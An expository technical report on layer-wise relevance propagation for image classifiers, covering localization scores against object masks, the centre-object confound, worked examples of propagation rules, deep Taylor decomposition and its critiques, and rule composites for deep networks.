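# Layer-wise relevance propagation and attribution localization: whether LRP heatmaps locate the evidence a classifier uses

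## What a heatmap claims and why object masks are used to check it

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining why an image classifier gave an image a particular score. It divides the score among the image's pixels. Each pixel's share is its relevance, and a heatmap shows these relevances as colours. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method, and later researchers extended it to newer kinds of neural network.

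Attribution localization is one way to grade such heatmaps. Annotators have marked the objects in several large collections of photographs, and the score is the share of a heatmap's positive relevance that falls inside the marked object. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues used this score to compare variants of LRP in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (2019). On the transparency reading, a high score shows that the heatmap reveals what the classifier uses. However, photographs in these collections often show a large object near the middle, so a heatmap could score well merely because its relevance is concentrated there.

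### Classifiers, logits and relevance

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of an image as numbers and returns a score for each class it can recognize, such as "cow", "horse" or "boat". The classifiers discussed here are neural networks, which compute these scores in layers. The first layer holds the pixels. Each unit in the next layer multiplies some of the pixel values by weights, adds up the products and passes on the result, usually after replacing a negative sum with zero. Later layers do the same with the results of the layer before them, and the last layer has one unit per class. The number at the "cow" unit is the logit for that class. Many classifiers then convert the logits into probabilities that add up to one, but each probability depends on all the logits, so the probability of "cow" can rise simply because the logit for "horse" fell. LRP usually starts from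 the logit because it concerns one class.

During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights over many labelled images until the right class tends to receive the highest logit. Bach and colleagues point out that this requires only one label per image, with no marking of individual pixels. If a photograph of a cow in a meadow is labelled "cow", nothing in the training ties the label to the animal rather than to the meadow.

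A pixel attribution method assigns every pixel in an image a number, its relevance, for a given class. Positive relevance stands for evidence for the class, and negative relevance for evidence against it. LRP also requires the relevances to sum to the class's logit. If a trained classifier gives this photograph a "cow" logit of 10, the positive relevances might sum to 13 and the negative ones to −3, with the negative relevance perhaps on part of the cow's back that resembles a horse's. Heatmaps conventionally show positive relevance in red and negative in blue. Each class has its own heatmap. For a photograph of a Bernese mountain dog and a tiger cat, Kohlbrenner and colleagues compute one heatmap for the dog's logit and another for the cat's. In a good pair, the red is on the dog in the first heatmap and on the cat in the second.

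A heatmap's relevances can add up to the classifier's score without the heatmap being correct. Bach and colleagues give a simple counterexample that divides the score so that every pixel's relevance has the same sign as the total. The sum is exact, but no pixel can count against a class that the classifier accepts, which they consider unrealistic for many problems. Many other divisions give the same total but put the relevance in different places, so choosing among them requires a check that doesn't depend on the sum.

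### Why there is no answer key

A heatmap is a statement about the classifier. In a heatmap for a photo of a cow, red over the cow means that the logit depended on those pixels, not that a cow is there. In this report, the object is the cow, the context is everything else in the image, and the evidence is whatever parts of the image the classifier's output depends on. The evidence may lie on the object, in the context, or both.

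Two classifiers could both give the photograph a "cow" logit of 10 while one responds to the animal's head, legs and hide and the other responds to grass, because in its training images nearly every cow stood in a meadow and few other things did. They give the same answers on ordinary photographs of cows, so their accuracy on those photographs would not distinguish them.

The grass classifier is hypothetical, but real classifiers often use similar shortcuts. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) explains that if most cows in the training data happen to be on grassland, detecting grass is a good strategy there, though it succeeds for the wrong reason. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) shows photographs of cows that a recognition system labels correctly on an Alpine pasture but misses or labels poorly on a beach. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines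 Really Learn* (2019), the cue is a source tag that happened to be printed on photographs of horses. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (2026) surveys earlier work and calls reliance on the background the best documented shortcut in natural images. The survey includes a case in which classifiers did well above chance on small, seemingly blank pieces cut from the pictures in object recognition benchmarks.

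Using evidence from the context is not always a mistake, either. *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas, 2025) gives the example of a dog pictured with its owners, who help identify which dog it is. It also gives an example where context is misleading, in which a cheetah is photographed after a snowfall in South Africa and the snow suggests a snow leopard.

Annotators outline objects consistently. In *Large-scale Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2021), four people outlined the objects in the same 100 images, and one person's masks overlapped another's by 98.7% on average. But annotators cannot outline the evidence a classifier used, because they see the image and the label but not the function that turned one into the other. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) describes the problem as circular,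 since anyone who could supply the true explanation of a classifier's output would already have a good explanation and would not need a method to produce one.

A surprising heatmap is therefore ambiguous. If the heatmap for "cow" highlights the meadow, the method may have failed on a classifier that relies on the cow, or it may have worked correctly on a classifier that relies on the grass. Mucsányi and colleagues hold that a viewer cannot distinguish these cases by a single visual inspection. Heatmaps that look right have a similar problem, because the viewer is judging them against a human idea of what makes a cow. They call this confirmation bias and find it in well-known papers that supported a new method largely with attractive examples.

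### The object as a stand-in for the evidence

According to Kohlbrenner and colleagues, practitioners had settled on a way of applying LRP based on how the heatmaps looked, without measuring whether it was better. With object masks, researchers could score heatmaps numerically instead of judging them by eye. Masks already existed for hundreds of thousands of photographs because researchers had needed them to train and test object detectors.

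Checking a heatmap against an object mask assumes that the classifier relies on the object. *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) explicitly assumes that when the prediction is "cat", parts of the cat are responsible for it, and that a good explanation should give them positive relevance. Kohlbrenner and colleagues argue that because an ideal classifier would predict from the object alone, a good method should mark the object and ignore the rest of the image. They acknowledge that neither of their datasets is free of contextual bias, but they "(necessarily)" assume that their classifiers rely mainly on the object, and they try to verify this by covering parts of the images.

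The cow photograph shows why that assumption matters. A faithful method is one whose heatmaps match what the classifier's output depends on. If the classifier relies on the cow, a faithful method puts red on the animal and scores high. The same method scores low on a classifier that relies on the grass, because it puts red on the meadow, even though this heatmap is just as faithful.

Another method might ignore the classifier and paint a red disc in the middle of every image. The cow stands in the middle, so the disc scores high for both classifiers. The score may fail to separate the disc from the faithful heatmap for the cow-reliant classifier, and it ranks the disc above the faithful heatmap for the grass-reliant one. *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* (2023) notes that a method which pushes relevance towards the foreground, whatever the classifier does, will score higher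 on metrics of this kind. *READ*, a study of video classifiers by Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026), includes a similar map called Centre among its controls, and the map's content does not depend on the video.

Real classifiers probably fall between the two invented ones. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) discusses brain scans, where a classifier may use both the tumour and other tissue. If a classifier similarly used both the cow and the grass in the meadow example, a faithful heatmap would be red on both and get a middling score. A heatmap that left out the grass would score higher but represent the classifier less accurately.

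A high score, then, can come from three sources: the classifier's reliance on the object, the method's faithfulness, and the object prior, meaning regularities in a dataset that let a heatmap score well without reflecting the classifier. These regularities include the object's central position, size and texture. A cow that fills half the frame receives half of any relevance scattered evenly over the image, and a method that responds only to edges and contrast will tend to highlight a patterned hide against smooth pasture. The object prior can raise the score alone, but reliance and faithfulness have to occur together. A faithful heatmap of the grass classifier, for example, scores low because that classifier does not rely on the cow. The transparency reading attributes a high score to reliance and faithfulness, so anyone who holds it has to show that the object prior did not produce the score.

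### The annotated datasets

The strength of the object prior and the definition of a hit depend on the photographs and how annotators marked them. Three datasets matter most here. *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge* (Everingham, Eslami and colleagues) describes PASCAL VOC, a yearly competition that ran until 2012 on photographs from Flickr. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the much larger competition that followed its example. Below, "ImageNet" means the images of that competition. Gao and colleagues later drew outlines on part of ImageNet and named the result ImageNet-S.

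| Dataset | Object classes | What annotators marked | Classes marked in one image |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | 20, including cow and horse | a box round every object of the 20 classes; outlines on a subset | one or several |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | a box round every object of the labelled class | one |
| ImageNet-S | 919 | an outline of each object | usually one; more than one in 8.6% of validation and test images |

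Images with several classes make the test harder. In a VOC photograph of a rider on a horse, each is context when the heatmap explains the other's class. Kohlbrenner and colleagues score each image-class pair separately, which gives about 15,000 measurements from about 10,000 images. A heatmap that is the same for every class cannot put most of its relevance inside both masks unless the masks overlap, as the boxes of a horse and its rider may well do.

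ImageNet gives each image a single label and leaves other objects unmarked, so in the mask, a dog beside the labelled object is part of the context. Russakovsky and colleagues report boxes for all 50,000 validation images, all 100,000 test images and about 40% of the training images. The organisers did not release the test annotations. Kohlbrenner and colleagues used the validation images, but they wrongly state that no others have boxes.

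A bounding box usually contains some background as well as the object. The ImageNet rules require the smallest box that contains every visible part of the object, but for a cow seen from the side, that box includes the grass between her legs and under her belly. Relevance on that grass is then counted as relevance on the cow. *Restricting the Flow* (2020) notes this problem for any object that is not rectangular. Outlines avoid it but are slow to draw. Everingham and colleagues estimate that outlining an object can easily take ten times as long as boxing it. For ImageNet-S, the annotators placed some 400 to 500 points along the contours in each image. They left out classes that have no clear outline, such as "bookshop", and set aside regions too hard to tell apart. They outlined objects in 12,419 validation images, 27,423 test images and about 9,000 training images. Current work still uses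 both kinds of mask. *HiLRP* (2026), which applies LRP to vision transformers, a newer type of network, takes its main masks from ImageNet-S and repeats the main comparisons with the boxes of VOC 2007.

Russakovsky and colleagues calculate that in an average class the object takes up 35.8% of the image in ImageNet and 24.1% in VOC. The mask can be much larger than one object. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) uses all the boxes of the predicted class as the mask, which covers 44.4% of its VOC images on average. Gao and colleagues laid the ImageNet-S masks on top of one another and found that objects tend to be near the centre. COCO and Open Images showed the same tendency, and Gao and colleagues guess that this is how people take pictures. The red disc may score somewhat lower on VOC, since Kohlbrenner and colleagues remark that many of its objects are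 off centre.

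## Computing an LRP heatmap step by step

LRP first runs the classifier on the image and records the value of every unit. It then works backwards, dividing the chosen class's logit among the units of the layer below, dividing each unit's share among the units one layer further down, and so on until it reaches the pixels. These shares are called relevance, and the formula for dividing them at each step is called a propagation rule. Different rules can distribute relevance differently, so the choice of rule affects how much of it falls inside an object mask.

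Bach and colleagues introduced LRP for both neural networks and bag-of-words models, an older kind of image classifier that uses statistics of small local patterns. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, credit Landecker and colleagues with an earlier proposal to pass a prediction backwards through hierarchical networks.

### Conservation and messages

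Let i be a unit in one layer and j a unit in the layer above. Unit i has the value xᵢ, which is a pixel value in the lowest layer, and wᵢⱼ is the weight on the connection from i to j. Unit i contributes zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ to unit j. The sum of these contributions and a constant bias bⱼ is zⱼ. Most of the networks discussed here then apply a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces a negative zⱼ with zero.

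LRP sets the relevance of the class's output unit to its logit, f(x). Conservation requires the total to stay the same in every layer down to the pixels p:

f(x) = … = Σⱼ Rⱼ = Σᵢ Rᵢ = … = Σₚ Rₚ

Bach and colleagues meet this requirement with messages, where Rᵢ←ⱼ is the part of unit j's relevance that goes to unit i. The messages from unit j must add up to Rⱼ, and the relevance of unit i is the sum of the messages it receives from the layer above. In their 2017 tutorial, Montavon and colleagues compare this to an electrical circuit, in which the current into each junction equals the current out.

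These conditions don't determine the size of each message. Bach and colleagues define LRP by a set of constraints, not by an algorithm, so formulas that produce different heatmaps can all count as LRP. Some of those heatmaps are useless. In the counterexample by Bach and colleagues mentioned earlier, the formula divides a single-layer classifier's score in proportion to the sizes of the contributions and ignores their signs. If one pixel contributes 5 and another −2, the score is 3 and the pixels receive 15/7 and 6/7. Giving each pixel its own contribution, 5 and −2, produces the same total and a more plausible explanation.

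*Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) describes two cruder heatmaps. One divides the score equally among all the pixels, and the other assigns the whole score to the first pixel. Both conserve the total for every image but depend only on the classifier's output.

### The basic rule on a small network

The simplest rule that Bach and colleagues propose makes each message proportional to the contribution that unit i made when the classifier processed the image:

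Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ

Later papers call this rule LRP-0 or LRPz. If a contribution has the opposite sign to the sum zⱼ, the message has the opposite sign to Rⱼ. A unit that reduced j's activation therefore receives negative relevance when Rⱼ is positive.

A network with two inputs, two hidden units and no biases is small enough to work through by hand:

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − 0.5x₂), h₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + x₂), f = h₁ + 2h₂

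For the input x = (1, 2), the contributions are as follows.

| Unit | Contribution of x₁ | Contribution of x₂ | Value of the unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| h₂ | −1 | 2 | 1 |

The output is f = 1 + 2 = 3. Of this, h₁ contributed 1 and h₂ contributed 2, so their relevances are 1 and 2. The input x₁ receives 2/1 times the relevance of h₁ and −1/1 times the relevance of h₂, which makes 2 · 1 − 1 · 2 = 0. The input x₂ receives −1 · 1 + 2 · 2 = 3. The basic rule thus gives the inputs the relevances (0, 3), which add up to the output. The relevance of x₁ is zero because x₁ raises the score through h₁ and lowers it by the same amount through h₂, not because the network ignores it.

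### Why the basic rule equals gradient times input

The gradient of f with respect to an input is the rate at which f changes when that input changes slightly. In a ReLU network without biases, the basic rule gives each input a relevance equal to this gradient times the input's value.

The proof works downwards from the output. Suppose that every unit j in some layer has the relevance Rⱼ = xⱼgⱼ, where gⱼ is the gradient of f with respect to xⱼ. This is true at the output, where the relevance is f and the gradient is 1. If unit j has a positive sum, the ReLU leaves it unchanged, so xⱼ = zⱼ and the message simplifies:

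Rᵢ←ⱼ = (xᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · zⱼgⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼgⱼ

A unit with a negative sum has the value zero, so it has no relevance to pass on, and small changes in its inputs don't affect f through it. Adding the messages from all the active units gives Rᵢ = xᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼgⱼ. The sum over j is the gradient of f with respect to xᵢ, by the chain rule. Relevance therefore also equals value times gradient one layer further down, and repeating the step extends this to the pixels.

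In the two-input network, the gradient for x₁ is 2 + 2 · (−1) = 0, and the gradient for x₂ is −0.5 + 2 · 1 = 1.5. Multiplying by the inputs 1 and 2 gives (0, 3) again. The 2017 tutorial explains why such products add up to the output. Without biases, doubling every input doubles f, and a piecewise linear function that scales this way equals the sum of its gradients times its inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) states that the products add up to the output only when f is linear. This condition is too strict, since the two-input network is not linear and its sum is exact.

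The connection to the gradient also explains why the basic rule's relevances can jump when the input barely changes. When x₁ is 1 and x₂ is just above 1, the output is about 1.5, h₂ is barely active, and the relevances are about (0, 1.5). If x₂ falls to just below 1, h₂ switches off and the relevances jump to about (2, −0.5), although the output hardly changes. A deep network has many such switches. Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, measured the effect on VGG-16, a 16-layer image classifier. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 changed the basic rule's heatmap by 1.5%, compared with 0.06% to 0.11% for the other rules they tested. Kohlbrenner and colleagues describe the basic rule's heatmaps for deep networks as overly complex and attribute this to gradient shattering, the tendency of gradients in such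 networks to become noisy.

### Other propagation rules

The other common rules differ only in the fraction of Rⱼ that goes to each unit below. In the table, a superscript plus or minus marks the positive or negative part of a number, and zⱼ⁺ and zⱼ⁻ are the sums of the positive and negative contributions to unit j. The last column gives the relevances for the two-input network.

| Rule | Fraction of Rⱼ that goes to unit i | Setting in the example | Relevances of x₁ and x₂ |
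|---|---|---|---|
| basic | zᵢⱼ / zⱼ | none | 0 and 3 |
| ε | zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ)) | ε = 0.01 | 0 and 2.96 |
| αβ | α · zᵢⱼ⁺ / zⱼ⁺ + β · zᵢⱼ⁻ / zⱼ⁻ | α = 1, β = 0 | 1 and 2 |
| γ | xᵢ(wᵢⱼ + γwᵢⱼ⁺) / Σₖ xₖ(wₖⱼ + γwₖⱼ⁺) | γ = 1 | 2/3 and 7/3 |
| flat | 1 / n, where unit j has n inputs | lower layer only | 3/2 and 3/2 |
| box (zᴮ) | (zᵢⱼ − lᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ − uᵢwᵢⱼ⁻) / Σₖ (zₖⱼ − lₖwₖⱼ⁺ − uₖwₖⱼ⁻) | lower layer only, inputs from l = 0 to u = 2 | 5/3 and 4/3 |

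#### The ε rule and what biases absorb

Bach and colleagues introduced ε because the basic rule divides by zⱼ, which can be close to zero. If two units contribute 100 and −99.9, their sum is 0.1, and the basic rule sends them 1,000 and −999 times the relevance of unit j. Adding ε, a small constant, to the denominator limits these amounts. According to Kohlbrenner and colleagues, it also reduces the influence of weak and noisy contributions.

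The constant absorbs some relevance, so in the two-input network, ε = 0.01 reduces the total from 3 to 2.99 at the hidden layer and to 2.96 at the inputs. With ε = 1, only 1.125 would remain. Kohlbrenner and colleagues report that practitioners use an ε far below 1.

Biases also affect the total. Bach and colleagues include the bias in zⱼ but send it no message, so the messages from unit j add up to Rⱼ(1 − bⱼ/zⱼ). If the contributions are 2 and −1 and the bias is 1, then zⱼ = 2 and the bias absorbs half the relevance. If the bias is −0.5 instead, then zⱼ = 0.5 and the units below receive twice Rⱼ. Bach and colleagues suggest spreading the difference over the inputs if necessary. Kohlbrenner and colleagues leave the bias out of the sum, which conserves the total, but the rule then no longer matches gradient times input exactly. Gibaru and Nyiri treat each bias as an extra unit with its own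 relevance, so the total is exact only if it includes the biases as well as the pixels.

#### The αβ rule and the sign of β

The αβ rule, also from the 2015 paper, divides the positive contributions by their sum and the negative contributions by theirs. Neither sum can cancel to nearly zero as zⱼ can, and the user chooses how much weight the negative contributions receive. With α = 1 and β = 0, the rule ignores them. In the two-input network, h₁ then passes its whole relevance of 1 to x₁, and h₂ passes its whole relevance of 2 to x₂. With this setting, the heatmap for a positive logit contains no negative relevance, but Kohlbrenner and colleagues warn that a negative logit can reverse the sign of all the relevances.

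The sign of β differs between papers. Bach et al. and Kohlbrenner et al. require α + β = 1, so α = 2 goes with β = −1. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) requires α − β = 1 and subtracts the negative term, so the same rule has α = 2 and β = 1. The name LRP-α2β1, used in the 2017 tutorial, follows the second convention. The setting α = 1, β = 0 is the same in both.

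Gibaru and Nyiri point out that the rule conserves relevance only if a unit has both positive and negative contributions. The output unit of the two-input network has only positive ones. With α = 2 and β = −1, software typically drops the undefined negative term but still doubles the positive one. The hidden units then receive 2 and 4, and the inputs receive 0 and 6, for a total of twice the output. Gibaru and Nyiri correct this by using α = 1 at units that have no negative contributions, which gives the inputs 0 and 3.

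Ignoring negative contributions can also assign relevance to an input that has no effect on the output, a problem Sarpong and Commey note for some rules. For example, the function f = ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), with a separate hidden unit for each term, does not depend on x₁. For x = (1, 1), the rule with α = 1 and β = 0 ignores the subtracted term and divides the output of 1 equally between x₁ and x₂, while the basic rule gives x₁ no relevance.

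#### The γ rule

The γ rule, which LRP researchers added in 2019, falls between the basic rule and the αβ rule with α = 1 and β = 0. It enlarges the positive weights and leaves the negative ones unchanged. With γ = 1, the contributions to h₁ become 4 and −1, and those to h₂ become −1 and 4. Each pair adds up to 3, so x₁ receives 4/3 of the relevance of h₁ and −1/3 of the relevance of h₂, which comes to 4/3 − 2/3 = 2/3. Similarly, x₂ receives −1/3 + 8/3 = 7/3. For any γ, the relevance of x₁ in this example is 2γ/(1 + 2γ), which rises from 0 under the basic rule towards 1 as γ grows.

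*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) writes the basic, ε and γ rules as one formula, which reduces to the basic rule when ε and γ are both zero. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) calls the γ rule particularly robust and leaves γ for the user to tune.

The simple formula assumes that the values xᵢ are not negative. A negative value multiplied by a positive weight makes a negative contribution to the unit above, and enlarging the weight would make that contribution more negative. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (2024) describes a generalized version for networks with negative values. It enlarges the contributions that have the same sign as the unit's sum, whatever the sign of their weights.

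#### The flat and box rules

The flat rule divides a unit's relevance equally among its inputs, regardless of their values or weights. Researchers use it in the layers nearest the pixels. In a convolutional network, a unit in these layers responds only to a small patch of the image, so the rule spreads relevance evenly over that patch. Kohlbrenner and colleagues call the rule unsuitable for fully connected layers. Every unit in such a layer receives input from all the units below, so the rule gives every lower unit the same relevance, as the 3/2 and 3/2 in the table illustrate.

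The box rule, from the 2015 paper by Montavon and colleagues, applies to the pixels, whose values have a known minimum l and maximum u. It compares each pixel with the value that would make the sum in the unit above smallest, which is l if the weight is positive and u if it is negative. In the example, x₂ has a negative weight to h₁ and is already at its maximum of 2, so it receives none of the relevance of h₁. The input x₁ has a negative weight to h₂, but at 1 it is below its maximum and lowers h₂ less than it could have, so it receives a third of the relevance of h₂.

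### Deep Taylor decomposition

The rules in the table all conserve the total exactly or nearly, but they divide the same output of 3 in six different ways. In 2015, Montavon, Bach and colleagues acknowledged that the choice among the rules then available was mainly heuristic. They proposed deep Taylor decomposition to give the rules a mathematical basis.

A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function near a chosen point, using the function's value and gradient at that point. If f is zero at the point x̃, the expansion gives

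f(x) ≈ Σₚ (gradient of f with respect to pixel p at x̃) · (xₚ − x̃ₚ)

and each term can serve as a pixel's relevance. The point x̃ is a root point. In the paper's illustration, a classifier detects buildings, and the root point is the same photograph with the building blurred. Only the building's pixels differ between the two images, so only they receive relevance. For a real classifier, finding a good root point requires a slow search that may fail. Bach and colleagues had also warned that the search can end at an image that looks the same as the original, which makes the resulting heatmap uninformative.

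Deep Taylor decomposition avoids this search by expanding one unit at a time. It treats the relevance of unit j as the unit's value multiplied by a positive constant. The root points are then easy to find, because they are the inputs for which the unit's sum is zero. In the two-input network, the relevance of h₂ is always 2h₂, so this assumption holds exactly. The root points of h₂ are all the points where x₁ = x₂. Three of them lead to different rules.

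| Root point of h₂ | How to find it from (1, 2) | Shares of h₂ = 1 for x₁ and x₂ | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | set both inputs to zero | −1 and 2 | basic |
| (1.5, 1.5) | move to the nearest root | 1/2 and 1/2 | w² |
| (1, 1) | reduce only the input with a positive weight | 0 and 1 | αβ with α = 1, β = 0 |

The w² rule divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights. Montavon, Bach and colleagues choose a rule based on the values a layer's inputs can take. They use w² if the inputs can be any real number, α = 1 and β = 0 if the inputs cannot be negative, and the box rule if the inputs have a minimum and a maximum. For a network with one hidden layer and no positive biases, they prove that these choices produce a heatmap that conserves total relevance and contains no negative relevance. They call such a heatmap consistent and use consistency as a formal test of correctness.

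The test is debatable because, as they acknowledge, ruling out negative relevance means assuming that nothing in the image counts against the class. Bach and colleagues had rejected their own counterexample because it relied on a similar assumption.

Montavon, Bach and colleagues also tried the method on a small network that detected a handwritten digit from 0 to 3 beside a digit from 4 to 9. Expanding the whole network around a nearby root point lost a large fraction of the relevance, while deep Taylor decomposition conserved it. This result supports the proof, but it is weak evidence that the heatmaps are faithful, because every method compared, including a simple map of squared gradients, put most of its relevance on the digit from 0 to 3.

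### The objection about root points

Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, argue that the theory does not justify the rules in deep networks. A ReLU network is linear, with a constant gradient, as long as the same units stay active. Sixt and Landgraf call a set of inputs for which this holds a linear region. If a root point lies in a different region from the input, its gradient may be quite different, and the expansion need not describe the network's output for the input. They prove that expanding the network layer by layer does not enlarge the region in which a root point is valid.

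Sixt and Landgraf then consider two ways of choosing the root points. If the root points stay fixed when the input changes slightly, the procedure reduces to the gradient multiplied by the difference between the input and the root point. This is close to gradient times input, although deep Taylor decomposition was meant to be more stable than the gradient. If the root points move with the input, each step of the expansion also depends on how fast they move. The theory hardly restricts this movement, so a suitable choice of root points can produce any heatmap. They conclude that a theory able to justify every explanation is insufficient.

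The practical rules avoid computing root points by assuming that the constant for each unit really is constant. Sixt and Landgraf argue that this can hold only within a linear region, and that nothing in the rules keeps the root points there. They calculated the root points for 1,000 random inputs to an untrained network with three layers of ten units. For each of the four rules they tested, some root points lay in a different region from the input. Some root points even gave the same output as the input, so the difference between root point and input could not explain that output. Sixt and Landgraf consider a network this small sufficient because one counterexample refutes a general claim, and they expect larger networks to do worse because they have far more regions. The experiment does not measure how much the problem distorts the heatmaps of a trained classifier.

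The objection weakens the justification for the rules more than the rules themselves. Bach and colleagues defined LRP without root points, and its messages conserve relevance whether or not a Taylor expansion is valid. The objection also doesn't show that the common rules are arbitrary, since they use simple root points rather than ones contrived to produce a particular heatmap. But deriving a rule from deep Taylor decomposition is not good evidence that the rule is faithful, because the theory allows three different answers even for the single unit h₂, where all three root points are valid. Sixt and Landgraf also quote a 2019 overview by LRP's developers that advises asking users what kind of explanation they find most understandable, which is a different criterion from faithfulness.

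Gibaru and Nyiri offer an alternative foundation that avoids the problem of invalid root points by using none. They start from a reference, a set of numbers recorded while the classifier processes the image, and look for a flow of relevance that conserves the total and divides it at each unit in the same proportions as the reference. They prove that exactly one such flow exists if no unit's reference numbers sum to zero. Taking the contributions zᵢⱼ as the reference gives the basic rule, and taking only their positive parts gives the αβ rule with α = 1 and β = 0. The user still has to choose the reference. Gibaru and Nyiri state that their theorem neither singles out one reference nor guarantees a faithful heatmap, and they test faithfulness separately.

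## Choosing propagation rules for convolutional networks and transformers

Early applications of LRP used the same propagation rule in every layer. According to Kohlbrenner and colleagues, this works well for shallow networks but often gives poor heatmaps for deep ones, so practitioners began to use different rules in different layers, an arrangement called a composite. Newer networks also contain components that the simple rules do not cover, and practitioners must decide how relevance passes through each one. These choices change the heatmap and its localization score even though the classifier stays the same.

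### Why one rule fails in deep networks

The basic rule equals gradient times input, so its heatmaps for deep networks contain the noise of shattered gradients. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, cite earlier measurements in which this noise grows with depth. The heatmap becomes speckled with positive and negative relevance, and the ε rule with its usual small constant hardly reduces the speckle. If the positive relevance is spread evenly over the image, the localization score is just the object's share of the image area.

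The αβ rule with α = 1 and β = 0 gives much smoother heatmaps. Under this rule, no unit can send a message larger than its own relevance. Binder and colleagues prove that the limits on αβ relevances, unlike the limit on the gradient, do not depend on the size of the network's weights. With β = 0, total relevance never exceeds the relevance at the output, however deep the network is. With α = 2, the limit is much weaker because it grows fourfold with each additional layer.

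The smooth heatmaps tend not to distinguish between classes. Kohlbrenner and colleagues found that using the αβ rule in every layer of VGG-16 highlights much the same areas for both animals in the photograph of the Bernese mountain dog and the tiger cat, since the rule tends to follow the same active features whichever logit it starts from.

Ignoring negative contributions also hides how strongly the inputs of a unit opposed each other. *Advancing Attribution-Based Neural Network Explainability through Relative Absolute Magnitude Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Vukadin, Afrić and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two inputs and two hidden units. The inputs contribute 2 and −1 to the first hidden unit and −5 and 6 to the second, so both units have the value 1, and the output is their sum, 2. The αβ rule with β = 0 gives each input a relevance of 1, and would do so even if the contributions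 to the second unit were −1 and 2. The basic rule gives −3 and 5, which reflects the stronger opposition in the second unit, but the rule would be unstable in a deep network.

### The standard composite

The composite that became standard uses each rule where its weakness does least harm.

| Part of the network | Usual rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected layers near the output | basic, or ε with a small constant | keeps evidence against the class |
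| Convolutional layers | αβ with α = 1 or 2, or γ | limits the noise that builds up over many layers |
| Layer nearest the pixels | flat or box | spreads relevance over a small patch, or takes account of the range of pixel values |

In the two-input network from the previous section, using the basic rule near the output preserves evidence against a class. Both hidden units have the value 1. Suppose the network has a second class with the logit g = 3h₁ − h₂ = 2. The basic rule gives the hidden units 3 and −1, and the αβ rule with β = 0 then passes these amounts to x₁ and x₂. The input x₂ therefore counts against the second class, although it counts in favour of the first. With the αβ rule in both layers, the inputs would receive 2 and 0, so x₂ would no longer count against the second class.

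Kohlbrenner and colleagues compared such combinations on VGG-16. Applying the αβ rule in the upper layers made the heatmaps lose their focus on the right animal, but applying it in the lower layers removed the noise without this loss. Composites also had higher localization scores than the same rules applied to every layer.

The γ rule offers a gradual choice between the basic and αβ rules for the convolutions. Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* that the user has to set γ for each layer. VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers, so trying five values in each would give more than a billion composites.

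### How the flat rule sets the resolution

The flat rule can also be applied beyond the first layer. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2016), in *Controlling Explanatory Heatmap Resolution and Semantics via Decomposition Depth*, introduced a cut-off point below which LRP ignores the weights and activations and distributes relevance evenly over each unit's inputs. Units below the cut-off affect the heatmap only through the position and size of their receptive fields.

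When convolutions over a single row of pixels each take in three neighbouring inputs, one layer of the flat rule gives each input a third of a unit's relevance. Two layers spread it over five pixels in the proportions 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, and three layers over seven pixels in the proportions 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3, 1. With each further layer, the relevance spreads wider and is densest at the centre of the unit's receptive field, whatever the pixels show.

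Kohlbrenner and colleagues demonstrate the effect on the tiger cat. Without the flat rule, the heatmap highlights the fur pattern. Applying the flat rule in the lowest three convolutional layers makes the detail coarser, and applying it in all convolutional and pooling layers produces a heatmap that marks only the general region of the cat. They note that this last heatmap closely resembles those from class activation mapping, an older technique that enlarges a coarse map from the top of the network to the size of the image.

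The 2016 paper suggests that a coarse heatmap could direct a pathologist to the tissue that a classifier classifies as malignant, and a fine one could then show which features it responded to. The choice of resolution also affects localization scores, because a coarse heatmap spreads some relevance from the edge of a cow onto the meadow. Part of that spread counts as relevance on the cow if the cow is marked by a bounding box, but not if it is marked by its outline. Two analysts can therefore get different scores for the same classifier and photograph by choosing different cut-offs.

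### Batch normalisation

Many convolutional networks rescale the output of each convolutional filter to keep training stable. This step, batch normalisation, turns a value s into

a(s − m) / √(v + δ) + c

where m and v are a mean and variance estimated during training, a and c are learned numbers, and δ is a small constant. After training, all of these are fixed, so the step only multiplies s by one number and adds another. LRP can still treat it wrongly, because LRP depends on how a network divides its calculation into layers as well as on the function it computes.

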